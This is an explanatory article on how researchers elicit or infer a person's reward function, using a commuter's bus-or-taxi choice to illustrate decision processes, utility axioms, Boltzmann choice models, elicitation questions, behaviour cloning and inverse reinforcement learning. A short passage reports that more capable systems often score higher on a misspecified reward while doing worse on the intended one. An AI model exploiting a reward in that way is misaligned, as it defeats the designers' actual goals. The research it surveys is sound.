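# Eliciting a person's reward function: why it is hard and why no rule says which one is right

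## What is a person's reward function?

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each step in a course of events, with higher numbers for better steps. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. If such a system is to serve one person, its reward function has to represent what that person wants, which somebody must first find out. Much technical work assumes that the reward can be observed, which Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, call "a convenient fiction". Because nobody can observe a person's reward function directly, researchers ask people questions or watch what they do, then work backwards to a reward function that would account for the answers or behaviour. How far this can succeed depends partly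 on what "a person's reward function" means, and different fields use the phrase for different things.

### A commute as a decision process

Researchers in reinforcement learning describe a task as a *Markov decision process*. For example, a commuter might choose between travelling to work by bus or by taxi. The *state* is everything about her present situation that affects what happens next, including where she is, the time, and whether it is raining. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as booking a taxi or walking to the bus stop. Her action leads to a new state, and this change is called a *transition*. She only partly controls it, because the bus she boards at 8:10 may arrive at 8:40 or get stuck at roadworks. The process therefore includes a probability for each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action,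 not on how she reached that state.

Her *policy* is the rule that links states to actions, such as "bus when dry, taxi when wet". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) defines a policy as a function that gives the probability of each action in each state, which also covers a commuter who takes a taxi on half of all wet mornings. Her *trajectory* on a particular morning is the sequence of states she encounters and actions she takes.

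The *reward* scores each step. Lambert's introductory example is a thermostat that receives +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. That is easy to write down because only one thing matters. The commuter cares about two, time and money. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, whose running example is a car journey, measure these by the trip's duration and its cost, and combine such measures by giving each a weight and adding. Suppose that each minute counts −1 for the commuter and each dollar −2. She would then pay a dollar to save two minutes, or $30 to save an hour. Her two ways of getting to work look like this:

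| Step | Bus | Reward | Taxi | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walk to the stop and wait, 10 min | −10 | Book, pay $15, wait 5 min | −35 |
| 2 | Ride 30 min, pay $3 | −36 | Ride 15 min | −15 |
| 3 | Walk to the office, 5 min | −5 | | |
| Return, no discounting | | −51 | | −50 |
| Return, discount factor 0.9 | | −46.45 | | −48.5 |

The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, and the taxi's is one point higher than the bus's. Often, a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards, so the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ at 0.9, the bus has the higher return, because the taxi passenger pays at the start, while most of the bus's negative rewards come later. (Such a steep discount over a few minutes is unrealistic, but it illustrates the effect.) The choice of discount factor is therefore a claim about what the commuter wants.

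The weights matter just as much. If a dollar counted −3 instead of −2, the undiscounted returns would be −54 for the bus and −65 for the taxi. The two tie when a dollar is worth 25/12, or about 2.08, minutes. Multiplying both weights by ten doesn't change how trips rank. Shi and Knox express this geometrically, saying that only the direction of the weight vector matters, not its length. With two terms, that leaves one number to find, her exchange rate between minutes and dollars.

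Reward is easy to confuse with *value*, which in this field means the expected return from a state onwards. Regan and Boutilier list this confusion among the difficulties of asking people about rewards, since a state can seem good merely because it can lead to good states. For example, a commuter gets nothing from standing at a wet bus stop and loses time. She may still rate the moment highly if the bus is just coming round the corner, and a programmer who recorded her rating as a reward would build a system that is rewarded for waiting at bus stops. Lambert points out that "value" can also mean a moral principle in discussions of AI ethics. Here it always means expected return.

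### Three senses of the phrase

An economist, a neuroscientist and an engineer could each speak of this commuter's reward function and mean different things, partly for historical reasons. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the word "reward" to experiments on animal behaviour, and the mathematics of preference to a separate tradition in philosophy and economics that goes back to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662.

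To an economist, a person's reward function is a mathematical summary of her preferences that assigns higher numbers to whatever she prefers. Nothing in her head has to correspond to the numbers.

Neuroscientists associate reward with a brain signal that drives learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how Schultz, Dayan and Montague studied dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrains of macaques in the 1990s. Between 55 and 80 per cent of these neurons fired more when a reward came unexpectedly, fired as usual when a fully expected reward arrived, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. The signal thus tracked the difference between the reward the animal expected and the reward it got. Later work with rats gave evidence that the signal causes learning. A rat that already knows one cue predicts food normally learns nothing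 about a second cue presented alongside it, but rats did learn about the second cue when Steinberg and colleagues stimulated their dopamine neurons with light.

A record of this signal would be a poor guide to what anyone wants. If the account holds for people, the coffee that the commuter gets every morning at the same counter produces no burst, however unwilling she would be to give it up. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found that dopamine release in rats also followed errors in predicting cues that had no value to the animals. Neuroscientists still argue over how to revise the theory, but their argument has little bearing on the difference between a signal that drives learning and a ranking of what someone prefers.

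To an engineer, a reward function is an instruction written for a machine. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the user defines the reward function "to encourage the agent to exhibit some desired behavior", where the agent is the system that learns. The function can include terms that nobody cares about for their own sake. Engineers often add small bonuses for intermediate steps to help a system learn, and Shi and Knox warn that these bonuses put the engineers' ideas of how to do a task into a function that should describe its outcome. For example, a navigation app might learn faster with a bonus for reaching the motorway early, even though its user doesn't care about motorways. The user may also want something that the engineer never thought to include.

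From here on, "a person's reward function" means the summary of preferences unless the text names one of the other senses. An engineer who wants to serve the commuter will try to make the machine's instruction match that summary, but the two functions can differ.

### What the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem provides

Why should preferences fit into numbers at all? The standard answer is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns *lotteries*, meaning options whose outcomes have known probabilities. A taxi ride that takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and an hour otherwise is a lottery. Write A ≽ B for "she likes A at least as much as B". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the four conditions, or axioms, which in slightly different notation are:

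- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. She may be indifferent, but she may not be without a view.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if A ≽ B, then mixing both with the same third option C, in the same proportion, does not change the order.

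A well-known defence of Transitivity is the money pump. A person might like B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, yet strictly prefer A to C. If she starts with A, she will swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to exchange C for A. She then has A again but less money, and the cycle can repeat. Continuity looks doubtful when one of the outcomes is death, since many people say that no chance of dying, however small, is worth $10. But as the encyclopedia points out, the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 note, which carries a small risk of death. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates Independence with two equally weighted coins. One pays an apple on heads, the other a banana, and both pay chocolate on tails. Anyone who prefers apples to bananas should choose the apple coin, because the chocolate is the same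 either way. Completeness is the hardest to defend as a requirement of rationality. Many philosophers think that rationality governs the judgements a person holds but does not require her to hold one about every pair of options.

If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, then there is a function u, called her *utility function*, such that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability. Conversely, anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies the axioms.

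The numbers come from a procedure that Frank Ramsey had already suggested in 1926. If the commuter's best outcome is a 20-minute journey and her worst is a 60-minute one, we can set their utilities at 1 and 0. We then offer her a choice between a certain 30-minute journey and a gamble between the two extremes, and vary the odds until she has no preference. If that happens when the gamble has a 90 per cent chance of the short journey, the 30-minute journey has utility 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Measured in minutes, it is only three quarters of the way from worst to best, which would give it a utility of 0.75. The extra 0.15 reflects her dislike of risking a very late arrival, which the simple formula of −1 per minute leaves out.

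The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If the worst outcome were −5 and the best 5, the 30-minute journey would get 4, and the scale would describe her preferences equally well. Any two such scales are related by u′ = a·u + b, where a is positive, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius are. An outcome therefore has no absolute utility, and the theorem gives no way to compare two people's scales. The encyclopedia gives the example of two people with identical preferences over holidays, where the best option is a dream come true for one and the best of a bad lot for the other.

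The theorem starts from preferences that are already coherent and turns them into numbers. It produces no utility function for someone who has not made up her mind or whose preferences run in a circle, and whether real people's preferences are coherent enough is a separate, disputed question. The theorem also leaves open what a person should prefer, since a utility function can reflect selfishness or devotion to others equally well. Even when a utility function exists, it may not describe the person's motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* record this objection against a related theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, whose derived functions "need not represent the agent's actual beliefs and desires".

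The theorem's utility function scores whole outcomes, here the entire journey, while a reward function scores each step. Bowling and colleagues show that a reward function can be derived from the utility function if the person's preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom. In effect, putting the same step before two different futures must leave her preference between those futures as strong as it was, or weaken it by a factor that depends only on the step. The utility of a whole course of events then equals the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest. A ten-minute wait that bothers the commuter far more before a job interview than before a day off would violate the axiom, unless the description of the wait mentions the interview. The commuter's minutes and dollars can be scored step by step, but whether every goal can be is a separate question.

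### From values to choices

A utility scale implies that she takes the better option every time. Real choices vary from one day to the next, so researchers who learn rewards from choices usually add a rule for the variation. The most common is the *Boltzmann choice rule*. For two options it reads

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(value of A − value of B))).

By the undiscounted figures above, the taxi is worth −50 and the bus −51. The difference is 1, so she takes the taxi with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. If the two options had equal value, the probability would be 0.5. As Lambert notes, only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to both values doesn't change the probability.

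If every reward in the table were ten times larger, the difference would be 10 and she would take the taxi on about 99,995 mornings in 100,000. Under this rule, the scale of the rewards, which von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves free, determines how consistently she chooses. Lambert calls the rule "a useful approximation of human preferences", and developers of language models use it, under the name of the Bradley–Terry model, to fit rewards to people's choices between pairs of answers. But it is a restrictive assumption about people. It always gives the better option more than half of the choices, so it can't represent a mistake that the commuter makes on most mornings.

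### Descriptive and normative questions

The Boltzmann rule is *descriptive* because it concerns how people actually choose. Under the rule, the commuter takes the worse option on 27 mornings out of 100, but that doesn't mean she should. *Normative* questions are about how she ought to choose, or which reward function a system acting for her ought to use.

The four axioms can be read as a description of how people choose or as a norm for how they should choose. The description can be false, because many people who choose one lottery from each of two pairs like those the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953 make choices that together violate Independence. This finding doesn't refute the norm, though one may wonder whether so many people are really being unreasonable. Even as a norm, the axioms require little. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents normative decision theory as a minimal account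 of rationality that sets aside which desires are appropriate.

Suppose the commuter's phone shows that she took a taxi on eight of the last ten mornings, and she says that she wants to spend less. We can use the record to answer the descriptive question of how she has been commuting. But whether her app should book a taxi tomorrow is a normative question, and we could not answer it just by recording more mornings. One cannot derive an "ought" from an "is", a principle that Lambert mentions by its old name, Hume's guillotine, after the philosopher David Hume.

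The distinction matters for each way of obtaining a reward function. An engineer can *design* one by choosing the terms and weights and adjusting them when the system does something unwanted. Shi and Knox observe that even experts mostly do this by trial and error. Design presupposes that the engineer knows what the function should reward. One can also *infer* a reward function from behaviour, such as the commuter's past trips, but this requires an assumption, like the Boltzmann rule, about how her wants produce her actions. Or one can *elicit* it by asking her questions, such as whether she would pay $12 more to arrive 25 minutes sooner. If she says yes and means it, a dollar is worth less than about 2.08 minutes to her, which rules out every reward function with a higher figure.

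## How can a person be asked for their reward function?

The question about paying $12 more for a taxi narrows down only one exchange rate. A full reward function needs a list of everything that matters to the person and a weight for each item. She can provide these by writing the function herself, answering structured questions, explaining what she wants in ordinary words, or reacting to what a machine does.

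### Writing the function by hand

Engineers mostly write reward functions by trial and error. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning, 92 per cent of whom had designed their latest reward function this way.

The same researchers had 30 experts write a reward function for a small task. A simulated creature moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another, and it should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without hunger. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The experts had to choose only four numbers, the rewards for being hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, or neither. Even so, 53 per cent of them submitted a function whose best policy failed at the task when the food and water were far apart.

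One participant gave a reward of 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, −1 for being both, 0.3 for being only hungry and −0.35 for being only thirsty. This ranking sounds reasonable, but the best policy under these rewards is to drink for ever, because the creature gets 0.3 on every step it stands at the water and drinks, while walking to the food risks steps with a reward of −1. Like this participant, 83 per cent of the experts scored situations one at a time, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up.

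Through trial and error, the experts also fitted their reward functions to the software they were using. Of the 22 who tried several functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a function that did far better than the submitted one with some standard learning algorithm. One of them replaced a function that scored 138,092 with one that scored 1,031. The researchers had told these experts exactly what the goal was, but someone trying to write down her own wants has no statement of the goal to work from.

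Published work contains similar errors. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications and proposed eight checks for reward functions. One check compares a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. If each step of progress earns +1 and a crash earns −1, a car that crashes after four steps gets 3, while the parked car gets 0. In the lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox reports that seven of the nine functions that allowed the comparison gave the crash the higher return, which presumably none of their designers wanted.

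Such checks need somebody to think of the right comparison. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that nobody can verify by hand whether a driving reward encourages some unwanted behaviour. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had 14 robotics experts revise driving rewards over four rounds, while software proposed new situations to test. He and Dragan had no true reward function to compare the results with, so they counted collisions, stops and other violations. The errors may also do more harm as systems improve. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that more capable systems often scored higher on the reward as written but lower on the reward their designers intended.

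### Gambles, trade-offs and swing weights

A person can answer the question "Would you rather crash or stay parked?" without knowing any reinforcement learning. Decision analysts, who help people and organisations make difficult choices, have developed systematic ways of asking such questions.

One of them, the *standard gamble*, set the utility of the commuter's 30-minute journey at 0.9 by varying the odds of a gamble until she had no preference. Knox uses it in reverse to test finished reward functions. For each function, Knox calculates the chance of a crash at which setting out and staying parked have equal expected return, and converts this into kilometres driven per collision, which anyone can compare with the record of human drivers.

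A *trade-off question* asks how much of one thing a person would give up for another, without involving probabilities. The commuter's bus takes 45 minutes and costs $3, and the analyst asks what taxi fare would make a 20-minute ride exactly as good. If she says $15.50, she would pay an extra $12.50 to save 25 minutes, so a dollar is worth two minutes to her.

Pairwise trade-offs become tedious when there are many items, so analysts often use *swing weighting*. The commuter imagines a journey that is worst on every item, say 60 minutes and $15, and chooses which item she would improve first. She picks time, and the swing from 60 minutes to 20 gets 100 points. She then judges that a fall in cost from $15 to $3 would be worth 60 points. That makes 2.5 points per minute and 5 per dollar, so a dollar is again worth two minutes. The points depend on the ranges. If the worst fare were $27, the swing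 in cost would be twice as large, and she should give it 120 points. If she were asked only whether time or money is "more important", her answer would therefore have no definite meaning.

The methods can give different results for the same person, because only the gamble reflects her dislike of risk. The analyst has to decide whether that dislike belongs in the reward function. Trade-offs and swing weights also assume that the separate values of time and price can be added together, so a saved minute must be worth the same whether the trip is cheap or expensive.

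### Asking in ordinary language

The analyst still needs to know which items to ask about. Shi and Knox start from whatever a person mentions and repeatedly ask why it matters, a method from the decision analyst Ralph Keeney. A driver who wants to avoid traffic and roadworks turns out to want a short trip, and one who avoids tolls wants a cheap one. "Drive smoothly" becomes "minimise passenger discomfort". They aim to separate what the person wants for its own sake from her ideas about how to get it.

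A language model can also turn a description directly into a reward function. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) built such a system for a racing game. Given a wish such as winning races while showing good sportsmanship, the model writes several reward functions as computer code, and the system trains a driver on each. A second model, which can watch video, picks the best driver, and a human comments on the driving before the next round. Ma and colleagues observe that words are vague and that a user may refine her idea of good driving only after watching some. In their test, the only human commentator was a member of the team, and they assumed that the video model could tell good driving from bad as well as people can.

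Instructions are hard to interpret even when they are clear. A robot told "Do not go into the water" can obey by standing still. We infer that the speaker didn't mean this by considering what else she could have said. If she had wanted the robot to stay put, she would have said so.

### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply this reasoning to nearly everything a person might do in front of a machine. They treat each action as a choice from a set of options, and they link each option to the machine behaviour it stands for. The person then follows the Boltzmann rule:

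P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where r(c) is the return of the behaviour that option c stands for, and the sum runs over all the options c′. The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect consistency.

| What the person does | Assumed options | What the choice suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Compares two trajectories | The two trajectories | The chosen one has the higher return |
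| Demonstrates a task | Every trajectory she could have performed | Few others have a higher return |
| Pushes a robot's arm | Every push she could have given | The corrected movement beats other corrections |
| Switches a robot off | Switching it off or doing nothing | Stopping beats what the robot was about to do |
| Gives an instruction | Every instruction she could have given | Behaviour that fits it beats behaviour that fits the others |
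| Writes a reward function | Every function she could have written | It leads to good behaviour in the situations she tested |

In the last row, the machine treats a hand-written reward function as evidence about what its designer wants rather than as a final order, so it stays uncertain about situations the designer never tested.

All the rows share one formula, so a system can combine different types of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, provided that each act is independent of the others given the reward function. The type of feedback a person chooses is also evidence about their reward function. A person who could have nudged a robot but switched it off instead probably thought it was about to do something much worse than take a slight detour.

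The weak point is the set of options the person chose from, which the researcher usually has to guess. Suppose someone switches a robot off because she doesn't know she can push its arm. A system that assumes she knew will conclude she saw a disaster coming. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong model of the human can lead a robot to a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

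People may also choose against their own wishes. Milli (2022) proves in *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* that, under one economic model of temptation, a person's choices between items cannot reveal what she wanted before she was tempted, but her choices between menus can. For example, if she prefers a menu without cake to the same menu with cake, this suggests that she wants to avoid eating cake, even if she would order it when it was available. The proof assumes that she correctly foresees her own temptation.

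### Choosing the next question

Suppose a second commuter pays in euros, and a system assumes that a minute is worth either €0.20 or €0.50 to her. It initially treats the two values as equally likely. She then pays €3 to save 10 minutes.

On the first hypothesis, the 10 minutes are worth €2, so paying leaves her €1 worse off. With β = 1, the Boltzmann rule gives this choice a probability of 1/(1 + e¹), or about 0.27. On the second hypothesis, the minutes are worth €5 and she gains €2, which gives 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. Bayes' rule weighs each hypothesis by how well it predicted her choice:

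P(€0.50 | she pays) = (0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.27) ≈ 0.77.

The result depends on β as well as on her answer. With β at 0.1, the same payment would raise the probability of the second hypothesis only to 0.54, because the system would expect her to choose almost at random. If she never made mistakes, the payment would rule out the first hypothesis.

To choose the next question, a system can calculate how much it expects to learn from each candidate. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, use the standard formula:

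expected gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | hypothesis).

H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that equals 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. The first term is the system's uncertainty about what she will say. The second is the part that would remain even if it knew her reward function, averaged over the hypotheses in proportion to their current probabilities. With the second hypothesis at 0.77, 0.78 bits of uncertainty remain about her, and four possible questions compare as follows:

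| Question | P(yes) at €0.20 | P(yes) at €0.50 | Expected gain, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay €1 to save 10 minutes? | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| Pay €3 to save 10 minutes, again? | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Pay €10 to save 30 minutes? | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| Take the red taxi, not an identical blue one? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Nobody can predict the answer about the red taxi, but that answer doesn't depend on the value of time, so the second term of the formula cancels out the uncertainty. The €10 question would settle nearly everything, partly because the Boltzmann rule assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. But she might not answer an unfamiliar question about €10 so reliably. The figure for the repeated question is also optimistic, since most people who hear the same question twice will repeat their first answer.

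Mindermann and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a flight-booking assistant. Alice adjusts its reward function until it picks the flight she likes best, a $7 non-stop. The assistant has never chosen an overnight flight by mistake, so she doesn't think about them, and the next time it buys her one. Their method would have offered her two reward functions, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight, and learned from her choice that she dislikes flying at night. In experiments with simulated users, the method's questions worked considerably better than random ones. Jeon and colleagues applied the same formula to types of feedback. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were most informative at the start and comparisons later, for fine-tuning.

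Shi and Knox use each answer to exclude every set of weights that contradicts it, without assigning probabilities, and choose the next question to cut the remaining region roughly in half. If a dollar is worth between one and five minutes, five answers narrow the range to an eighth of a minute. The number of questions grows only slightly faster than the number of weights. Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that the answers can never conflict, since every question leaves some weights possible whichever way the person answers. But this also means that one careless reply can exclude the correct weights for good, and no later answer will expose the mistake.

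### Scoring a candidate reward function

Another approach is to let the person rank some trajectories and then measure how well a proposed reward function reproduces her ranking. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, call their measure the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. If P pairs come out in the same order and Q in the opposite order, then without ties it equals

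(P − Q) / (P + Q).

The coefficient runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for full agreement, and a longer formula handles ties. Suppose a safe drive has a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of the safe drive and a 10 per cent chance of the crash then has an expected return of 4, which ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings of these four options agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

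The researchers tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, using the same food-and-water task as Booth and colleagues. In each round, a participant saw an "expert" ranking of 12 trajectories and had to choose between two reward functions. Without the coefficient, participants picked the function that trained the better system 65 per cent of the time. With it, they did so 93 per cent of the time, and 95 per cent when they also saw a chart of the disagreements. But they only chose between ready-made functions, and the researchers had generated the "expert" ranking from the task's own score.

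In a follow-up that came closer to real design, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated moon landing. This time a human expert, one of the researchers, had judged 148 pairs of video clips. Six participants had the coefficient's help, and systems trained on their reward functions landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the other five. The groups were tiny, and the reported standard error for the unaided group is also 20 points, which is possible only if one of its five functions worked nearly every time and the other four almost never. Participants still adjusted their weights about 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

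The coefficient measures how closely a reward function agrees with a set of rankings, whatever their source. Ma and colleagues use it to discard unpromising reward functions before training, but their rankings come from the video model, so a high score shows agreement with how that model ranks driving.

### What is on the list

Two proposals from 2026 try to cover the whole process of turning a description into a finished reward function. In August, Shi and Knox set out three steps: find the person's fundamental objectives, choose measurable features to stand for them, and fit the features' weights by asking the person questions. They prove results about the procedure but report no experiment with people.

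The middle step is the most delicate. Passenger discomfort has no natural unit, so they suggest measuring it with a satisfaction score. They assume every objective has a measurable stand-in, and suggest that one might redefine any objective that lacks one. This would make the procedure work by changing what the person said she wanted. To shorten the list, they also let the causes of an outcome replace it. For example, distance and speed could replace a trip's duration because together they determine it. But duration is distance divided by speed, which no weighted sum of the two can reproduce.

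In September 2026, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill automated the interview in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*. One language model plays the person and another the interviewer, and together they produce a short list of features with a plausible range for each. The system then invents trajectories by drawing values from those ranges. For a policy on pandemic lockdowns, it might ask whether few critical cases under a long, strict lockdown are better than more cases under looser rules. The two options differ in at most two features, to make them easier to compare. Since the trajectories are imaginary, nobody has to try out a bad policy to ask about it.

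The researchers tested the method on lockdowns, insulin doses and motorway traffic, with two known reward functions for each, and scored the results with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. After 2,000 noisy simulated answers, the learned functions for insulin scored 0.74 and 0.71. When they skipped the interview and used the simulator's raw readings as features, the scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07. They also had a language model answer the questions using a written description of the goals, of the kind a careful person might supply. For the first insulin function, the reward function learned from these answers scored 0.85, while one that a model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. Writing the reward function directly worked better for one of the traffic functions.

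No human answered any of these questions, and 2,000 answers is a lot to ask of one person. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can judge imaginary trajectories sensibly, especially when some are physically impossible.

Even perfect answers about an imagined trajectory could not reveal that a feature is missing, because the trajectory is only a list of values for the chosen features. The same is true of Shi and Knox's questions and of the two hypotheses about the euro commuter. Muslimani and colleagues state in a footnote that the moon-landing study assumed its eight features were sufficient. The software could ask Alice about overnight flights, which she had forgotten, only because they were already on its list. Video of real behaviour gives a person more chance to notice a missing feature, but only if the clips happen to differ in that feature.

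A missing feature also distorts the weights inferred for the others. Suppose the first commuter likes the bus because she can sit and read. A system whose only features are minutes and dollars will infer from her repeated choice of the slower journey that she places little value on her time. It may then put her on an even slower bus, on which she has to stand.

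## Why does copying an expert not reveal what a person wants?

A system can copy the commuter's trips without a list of features and without asking her any questions. Training a system to reproduce an expert's trajectories without working out a reward function is called *imitation learning*, and engineers use it widely, especially in robotics. But a copy only shows what someone does. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to work out the reward function behind the behaviour, which is difficult because very different wants can lead to the same actions.

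### Copying what the expert does

The simplest kind of imitation learning is *behaviour cloning*. An engineer records the expert's states and actions, then fits a policy that makes the recorded actions as probable as possible. The fit minimises the average of −log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action a in state s. The penalty is 0.22 if that probability is 0.8, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), demonstrations capture things that are hard to specify, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup, and learning from human demonstrations has solved some tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods compared with it could not.

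The fit covers only situations that the expert got into. Suppose a cloned driver makes a wrong move on 1 per cent of steps. If it recovered at once from every slip, it would be off the expert's path for about one step in 100. But a slip may leave the car halfway onto the verge, where the expert never was, and the recordings contain nothing about how to get back. If the clone never recovered, it would be lost for 37 of the first 100 steps on average, and for 114 of the first 200. Researchers call these *compounding errors*. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives the usual form of the bound:

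expert's return − clone's return ≤ C(H) · ε.

Here ε is the copying error on the expert's own trajectories, H is the number of steps, and C(H) measures how fast errors build up. In the worst case, errors grow as 2^H. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes the problem as milder when there are finitely many states and actions. For continuous control, such as steering, it cites a proof that changing the learning procedure alone cannot stop errors from growing exponentially.

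A standard remedy is DAgger ("data aggregation"), which *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes. The clone acts, the expert states the right action in each situation the clone reaches, and the engineer adds these answers to the data and retrains the clone. In the experiments of *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), errors grew strongly with task length under behaviour cloning and more weakly under DAgger. The results also suggest that the main cause may be misspecification rather than a shortage of demonstrations. Misspecification means that no policy of the type being fitted can match the expert.

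Even a perfect copy of an expert would perform no better than the expert. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) observe in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that learning from demonstrations requires a user who can already do the task nearly optimally, and that it typically doesn't lead to strongly superhuman performance. A chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss can play against itself until it beats every human, while a perfect copy of a grandmaster would make the same blunders as the grandmaster.

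Copying a person's behavior also gives no guidance when circumstances change. If the commuter's bus fare doubles, a record of her trips at the old fare contains no example of what she would do at the new one. Predicting that would require knowing why she took the bus.

The person who is best at a task is also often not the person whose wishes matter. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that a model fitted to Pittsburgh taxi drivers' routes correctly predicted nearly 80 per cent of the routes held back for testing. These routes reflect what the drivers know and how they earn their money. A passenger who gets carsick might want a slower route with fewer bends, and no amount of data on skilled driving would show that. A commuter's own trips are better evidence of her wishes, but she may not know the quickest way to work.

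### Inferring the goal behind the behaviour

The idea of working backwards from behaviour to a goal is older than machine learning. In 1964 the control theorist Rudolf Kalman asked when one could recover the cost function that a controller was minimising. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, brought the question to Markov decision processes. They assume that the expert acts optimally and that we know how each action changes the state. In every state, the expert's action must then be worth at least as much as taking any other action once and following the expert's policy afterwards. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition as

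(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

R lists the reward for each state. P_π contains the transition probabilities under the expert's policy, and P_a contains those for taking action a in every state. Multiplying R by (I − γP_π)⁻¹ gives the value of each state, which is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onward. The condition is a set of linear inequalities, and the reward functions that satisfy all of them form the *feasible reward set*.

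Many reward functions fit the expert's policy, so Ng and Russell choose the one under which that policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Their method also favours functions that reward few states. These criteria produce a single answer, but they are conventions. They would assign a strong preference for the bus to a commuter who only slightly prefers it.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as minutes and dollars. If the commuter takes eight taxi trips (20 minutes and $15 each) for every two bus trips (45 minutes and $3 each), she averages 25 minutes and $12.60 per trip. Any policy with the same averages has the same return as hers, whatever the weights are. A system can therefore do exactly as well as she does by matching her averages, without learning her reward function,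 which depends on how she weighs time against money.

Real demonstrations are noisy, and methods based on a clear winner handle them badly. Brian Ziebart and colleagues therefore developed *maximum-entropy* methods, which were the most popular formulation as of Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). These methods pick the most random policy that matches the expert's feature averages, to assume as little as possible beyond the data. That policy follows the Boltzmann choice rule, applied to the value of each action. To find the weights, the computer starts with a guess, works out how often a Boltzmann chooser with those weights would take each action, and compares the resulting averages with the observed ones. It then changes each weight in proportion to the gap and repeats until the averages match.

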